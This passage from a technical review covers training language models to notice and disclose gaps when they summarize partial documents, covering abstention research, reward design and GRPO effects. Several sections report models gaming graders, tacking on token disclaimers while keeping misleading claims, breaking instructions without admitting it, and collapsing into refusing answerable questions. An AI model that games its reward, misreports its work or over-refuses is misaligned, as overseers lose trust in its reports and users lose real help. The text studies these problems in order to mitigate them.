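| HiSS | 53.7% | 37.9% | 44.4 |
| HiSS with TRACER | 55.3% | 66.8% | 60.5 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 45.0% | 63.8% | 52.8 |
| Step-by-step prompt with TRACER | 48.5% | 79.3% | 60.2 |

TRACER found many more half-truths with slightly better precision, but about half of the claims that the programs rated half-true were not half-true. The programs ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, so current models may do better. They also received evidence from PolitiFact's articles, so the results show how well software can recognize a decisive omission when it has the missing facts, which is the grader's task rather than the summarizer's.

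Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on much less material, showing them a public claim and brief details of its context without the full evidence. The models could often work out what readers would conclude, but were much worse at identifying what made the claim misleading, especially when the cause was an omission. A tester could use such models to predict which fragments will give readers a strong impression, and have human readers decide only whether the full source overturns that impression.

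When the full source is unavailable, other accounts of the same events may show what is missing. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) describes a system that compares a news article with related coverage to find information the article left out. For an article about cities that limit their cooperation with immigration authorities, it found a report that Chicago was suing over threats to its funding. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) also has a model write out the missing fact, so later steps can use its meaning and not just a label for the type of omission. Both systems aim to detect misinformation in general. A difference between two articles may only reflect what their editors found interesting. This approach could help with a clip of a senator, which reporters may have covered, but not with a charity's minutes.

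## How models could be trained to handle fragments

The easiest way to change how a model handles fragments is to add an instruction to its prompt, such as "State which part of the source you have, and warn the reader if the rest may change its meaning." Adding one sentence greatly reduced unsupported claims in Mohammadi's pilot. But Mohammadi also cites a 2026 study by Setiawan, who found that telling small models to abstain works well when evidence is missing, but not when it is misleading. A fragment that omits an exception is closer to misleading evidence, because it seems to answer the question.

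Examples in the prompt can help too. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) gave a small model five worked examples, including one unanswerable question. The model then declined 59.2% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, but it also declined 23.2% of answerable ones, up from 18.8%.

A developer can also put a separate detector in front of the model. The one in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) lowered the average rate at which 12 models answered on insufficient evidence from 63.6% to 51.1%, but it also lowered the rate on sufficient evidence from 86.1% to 78.3%.

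Training would have to teach the model to act on a gap it detects even if nobody asked it to look for one, since few users will. It would also have to teach the model not to mention a gap that is harmless, as it is for the student who only wants Darwin's sentence in plainer English.

### Making examples from full documents

A developer can make training examples by cutting full documents, as in the paired test. The training documents must differ from the test documents, or the model may pass the test by remembering the documents.

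Nobody seems to have published a method for training models to handle fragments when they summarize. The nearest work is on question answering. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made unanswerable examples by replacing the passages that supported the answer with irrelevant ones. It kept the number of passages the same and used passages that a search had returned for the question, so that a model couldn't tell answerable and unanswerable examples apart by superficial patterns.

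They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to state whether the evidence was sufficient. It correctly handled 74.9% of unanswerable questions about research papers, up from 42.2%, but its score on answerable ones fell from 78.8% to 74.3%.

Training on partial documents can also teach a model to fill gaps from its own knowledge. *ChipLingo* (2026) trains a model for chip designers this way, using examples that contain half of the relevant documents and the complete answer. This may suit an expert assistant in a stable field, but a model trained like this on board minutes would learn to guess what happened under missing agenda items.

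Developers could use cut documents in three kinds of training. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate good summaries. A good summary of items 1 to 5 of the minutes could be "In items 1 to 5, the board approves the sale of the hall, subject to a valuation whose result is not in this part." The writer must not use item 9, even as a hint, because the model would learn to make up endings. Similarly, the first chunk of the staff handbook contains no clue to the exception, so an example that warns of one would teach the model to warn without evidence.

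*Preference training* uses two summaries of the same fragment, with one marked as better. For items 1 to 5, the better summary mentions the missing valuation. For items 5 to 9, which include the board's later decision, it has no needless warning. The two summaries should be equally long and fluent, so that the model learns from the warning and not the style. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a preference method called TrustAlign made Qwen3-4B far too cautious. The model refused 96.6% of unanswerable questions on one benchmark but answered only 11.5% of the answerable ones correctly.

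In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes summaries and a grader that has the full source scores them. The model can learn from its own mistakes this way, but it will also learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. On the research-paper questions, Zhao and colleagues got better results from reinforcement learning than from supervised training on their data. The supervised model scored 67.3% on unanswerable questions and 62.3% on answerable ones.

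### From noticing a gap to acting on it

Training has to help a model act on gaps as well as notice them. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often noted that a value was missing from a question, then assumed one and answered anyway. In one question, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices. The model has to work out how many slices are left without being given the total.

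Gu and colleagues measured this with a judge model. The *detection rate* is the share of questions with missing information where the model's reasoning identifies the gap. The *overall abstention rate* is the share of those questions where the final answer abstains, which includes asking for the missing information. Dividing the abstention rate by the detection rate gives *abstention at detection*, the share of identified gaps that the model acted on. The division is valid because, in a manual check of 200 abstaining responses, all had also identified the gap.

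The experiments used two open models, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Under plain reinforcement learning, a model earned 1 point for abstaining when information was missing or for answering a complete question correctly, lost 1 point for abstaining on a complete question, and received 0 otherwise.

Gu and colleagues' method, *Judge-Then-Solve*, makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The model lists the known information, checks whether anything is missing and writes a verdict. If the verdict is "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and abstain. Gu and colleagues first taught this format with 1,091 supervised examples. In the reinforcement learning that followed, they also rewarded the model for keeping to the format and acting on its verdict, and slightly favored shorter responses when the model failed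 to abstain.

| Model and method | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Acted on noticed gaps | Answered complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 100% |
| DeepSeek, instruction only | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek, plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% | 99.4% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 92.4% |
| Qwen, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 100% |
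| Qwen, instruction only | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 98.8% |
| Qwen, plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% | 94.7% |

An instruction to check for missing information did about as well as plain reinforcement learning. That is a reason to try the instruction first, though the trained models didn't need it. Judge-Then-Solve did better than both and nearly eliminated the gap between noticing and acting. But it hardly improved Qwen's detection over the instruction, so Qwen still missed more than a quarter of the gaps. (The paper elsewhere gives Qwen's detection rate after plain training as 77.8%, which would leave a wider gap between noticing and acting.)

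The method also made the models less useful on complete questions. DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 86.8% and Qwen's from 97.5% to 93.4%. These figures seem to cover only the questions the models answered, so the full loss is larger. Supervised training alone was worse, because Qwen then answered only 76.8% of complete questions. Gu and colleagues ran each kind of training only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

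### Rewarding a model for stopping in time

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) first asked people whether math and common-sense questions were answerable. The 83 participants who passed an attention check recognized unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones.

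Reasoning models abstained less reliably than people, and also less reliably than versions of the same models without reasoning training. They typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept going. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore designed a reward, called SURE, that penalizes this extra reasoning:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

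Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. A model that first identifies missing information in sentence 10 and correctly abstains after sentence 40 scores 0.625, but it would score about 0.92 if it stopped after sentence 12. The penalty is zero if no sentence mentions missing information.

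Training four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters improved their abstention on unanswerable questions by an average of 14.7% according to the paper's abstract, or 17.5 percentage points according to its results section. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, compared with 9 points under a reward that only penalized length. The models' reasoning was 44% shorter.

The special reward, SURE, increased correct abstention less than a reward for accuracy alone did. On most kinds of question in one benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter models abstained correctly in 69% of cases before training, 77% with SURE and 85% with the accuracy-only reward. However, accuracy on answerable questions stayed at 72% with SURE and fell to 69% with the accuracy-only reward. A developer who cares mostly about missed gaps might prefer the simpler reward.

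Both studies concern underspecified questions, which lack information needed for a single answer, so we can only infer that their methods would work for summaries. What is missing is fairly clear from a question about pizza slices, but not from "Summarize this." The right response also differs, because a model given items 1 to 5 of the minutes should summarize them and limit its claims instead of refusing. SURE could even make summaries worse, since it penalizes a model for noting a gap and then continuing, as a good summarizer does.

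The best results also don't show that models will act on missing information without being prompted. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained and tested their models with a prompt stating that information might be missing, and Judge-Then-Solve puts its rules in the model's instructions. Gu and colleagues provide better evidence, because their plain reinforcement learning more than doubled abstention without such rules.

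### A reward for warnings

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a needed distortion warning, −1 for a missed one, −0.2 for a needless one and 0 for correct silence. If p is the chance that a fragment misleads, the expected rewards are:

- Warning: p − 0.2 × (1 − p)
- Silence: −p

Warning has the higher expected reward when 2p > 0.2 × (1 − p), or when p is above about 9%. Doubling the penalty for a needless warning to 0.4 raises the break-even point to about 17%. To match the earlier decision rule and make the model warn at 2%, a developer can set this penalty to about 0.04.

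Rewards that look neutral can unintentionally set a high threshold. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a common scheme for questions, which gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, makes a model answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

The training method can also change the threshold. Both studies used group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, in which a model writes several responses to the same prompt and learns from how their scores compare. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary.

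Suppose a model writes eight summaries of one fragment, and four include a warning. If the fragment misleads, a warning scores 1 and silence scores −1, and this adjustment leaves those scores unchanged. If the fragment is fair, a warning scores −0.2 and silence scores 0, and the adjustment changes these to −1 and 1. The small penalty for a needless warning then counts as much as the large one for a missed warning, so the break-even probability that the fragment misleads rises from 9% to 50%.

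A developer can avoid this by leaving out the division. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that the division made models overconfident when predicting uncertain outcomes, while models trained without it stayed roughly calibrated. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, also omits it and shows that the distortion can take other forms, such as predictions that are too flat.

The mix of training examples also affects when a model warns. Suppose half of the training fragments mislead but only 8% of real ones do, as in the earlier invented test. A model that learned in training to warn when the chance that a fragment misleads is above 9% would warn in use when the true chance is above about 0.9%. The developer can correct this by giving each fair fragment 11.5 times the weight of a misleading one, which restores the real proportions.

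### Warning about everything, or nothing

A model that is penalized too little for needless warnings will attach one to every text. Liang and colleagues saw a similar effect when a model could decline to answer questions. A small model trained without any penalty for declining answerable questions declined 36.2% of them. With a penalty of −1, it declined 20.4%, and its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 46.1% to 57.2%.

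Penalizing errors can also teach a model to abstain from questions it can answer. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a reward that penalized wrong answers and gave 0 for abstaining. They tracked questions that the model answered correctly at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the model's median chance of choosing to answer them fell from 100% to less than 1%.

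The difficult questions in the training set had taught the model to abstain on almost every question, which left it with almost no successful answers to learn from. The average reward can rise during such a collapse because abstaining avoids penalties, so a developer who watches only the average reward may think training is going well.

The warning reward could cause a similar collapse, in which the model learns never to warn before it learns to recognize misleading fragments. If 8% of fragments are misleading, a model that can't yet tell which ones averages about −0.10 by always warning and −0.08 by never warning, so never warning scores slightly better.

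Che and colleagues recommend separating the estimate from the decision. The model always reports a probability, c, and training scores it by 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a fragment, the event would be that it misleads. A report of 10% then scores 0.99 if the fragment is fair and 0.19 if it misleads, and over many fragments the model scores best by reporting the true chance. The developer sets the threshold for warning after training, so the same model can warn more readily about a contract than about screenshots of abusive messages. In their experiments, Che and colleagues also rewarded correct answers and read the probability from the model's internal state. They did not test probabilities that the model states in words.

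*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) offers a simpler safeguard, which lowers the reward for refusing when a batch of responses contains more refusals than expected and raises it when there are fewer. A developer who knows how many training fragments are misleading could adjust the reward for warnings in the same way.

### Treating an ellipsis as the only signal

If most misleading fragments in the training set contain an ellipsis and most fair ones don't, the model can score well just by checking for one. Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of shortcut by making their answerable and unanswerable examples look alike.

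Knowing for certain that a text was cut is only weak evidence that the cut distorted it. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tested a truncation flag that software sets whenever a text exceeds the available space. The flag caught every case in which the cut removed decisive evidence, but only 33.3% of the flagged cases had lost such evidence. That figure depends on where the test placed the evidence and doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary documents. The paper recommends responding to a flag by rereading the text with more space or another method, not by rejecting it.

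Notices can also be false. In an example from *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), a search tool searches only the first 1,000,000 of a transcript's 1,261,167 characters, but reports that it searched the full text and didn't find the word it was looking for. A model that treats every notice as true would tell the user that the word isn't in the transcript.

To keep a model from relying on signs of truncation to judge whether a fragment is misleading, developers can put ellipses, "page 3 of 12" and truncation notices in fair and misleading fragments equally often, and cut some texts without leaving any mark. They can then add or remove an ellipsis in a test fragment without changing its meaning. If the model's estimate of the risk that the fragment is misleading changes much, the model has learned to rely on the marks.

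### Adding a disclaimer and keeping the claim

A model rewarded for including a warning could also learn to write, "The board is selling the hall. This summary may not reflect the complete minutes." The disclaimer would earn the reward, but the reader would still believe that the board is selling the hall.

Existing graders would often miss this. During training, Gu and colleagues' judge was given only the last two paragraphs of the final answer. That is enough for a short math problem, but a long summary could pass because of a closing disclaimer even if its opening gave a false impression. Zhao and colleagues' reward gives credit for stating that the evidence is insufficient and does not score any answer that comes with that statement. They did this to discourage the model from relying on memory, but it also means that a confident wrong answer is not penalized if the disclaimer is included.

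One remedy is to reward a useful warning more than a generic one. Liang and colleagues gave a model 0.3 points for declining an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. The model did both on 55.1% of unanswerable questions with the extra reward and 50.2% without it, a modest improvement.

For summaries, the grader should judge the claim and the warning together. If a reader would still conclude that the sale is going ahead, the grader can give no credit for the warning. It should also check the summary without its last sentence, since readers often stop early or copy only the main claim.

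### Pleasing graders who prefer confidence

People and judge models may give a summary higher marks if it sounds confident. There seems to be no direct test of whether warnings about fragments lower a summary's marks, but related evidence makes it likely. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) acknowledges that some datasets reward a confident guess more than honestly admitting uncertainty. Liang and colleagues found that leaving unanswerable questions out of training raised accuracy on answerable ones from 57.2% to 67.5%. A developer who looked only at that accuracy would have chosen the model trained without unanswerable questions, even though it declined just 4.4% of them, compared with 68.1% for the model trained with them.

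To counter this, the developer can ask graders the paired test's narrow questions instead of which summary is better. Before training, the developer can also show graders pairs of summaries that are identical except that one leaves out a needed warning. If the graders prefer the version without the warning, training on their scores will teach the model to omit such warnings.

Developers could also reward honesty separately. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, a "confession", about whether its answer had followed instructions. A separate grader scored the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affected the reward for the main answer. In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke instructions without admitting it in an average of 4.4% of cases. When OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for the main answers and the model learned to fool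 it, the confessions still became more accurate.

A developer could train a model to report which parts of a source it received and which of its claims depend on missing text. Software could check the list of received parts against a record of what the model was given, so that score wouldn't depend on a grader's judgment. But OpenAI's confessions, a similar kind of self-report, reveal bad behavior without preventing it. A report that only the developer sees could help find summaries that don't disclose missing text, but the reader still needs to be told in the summary itself.
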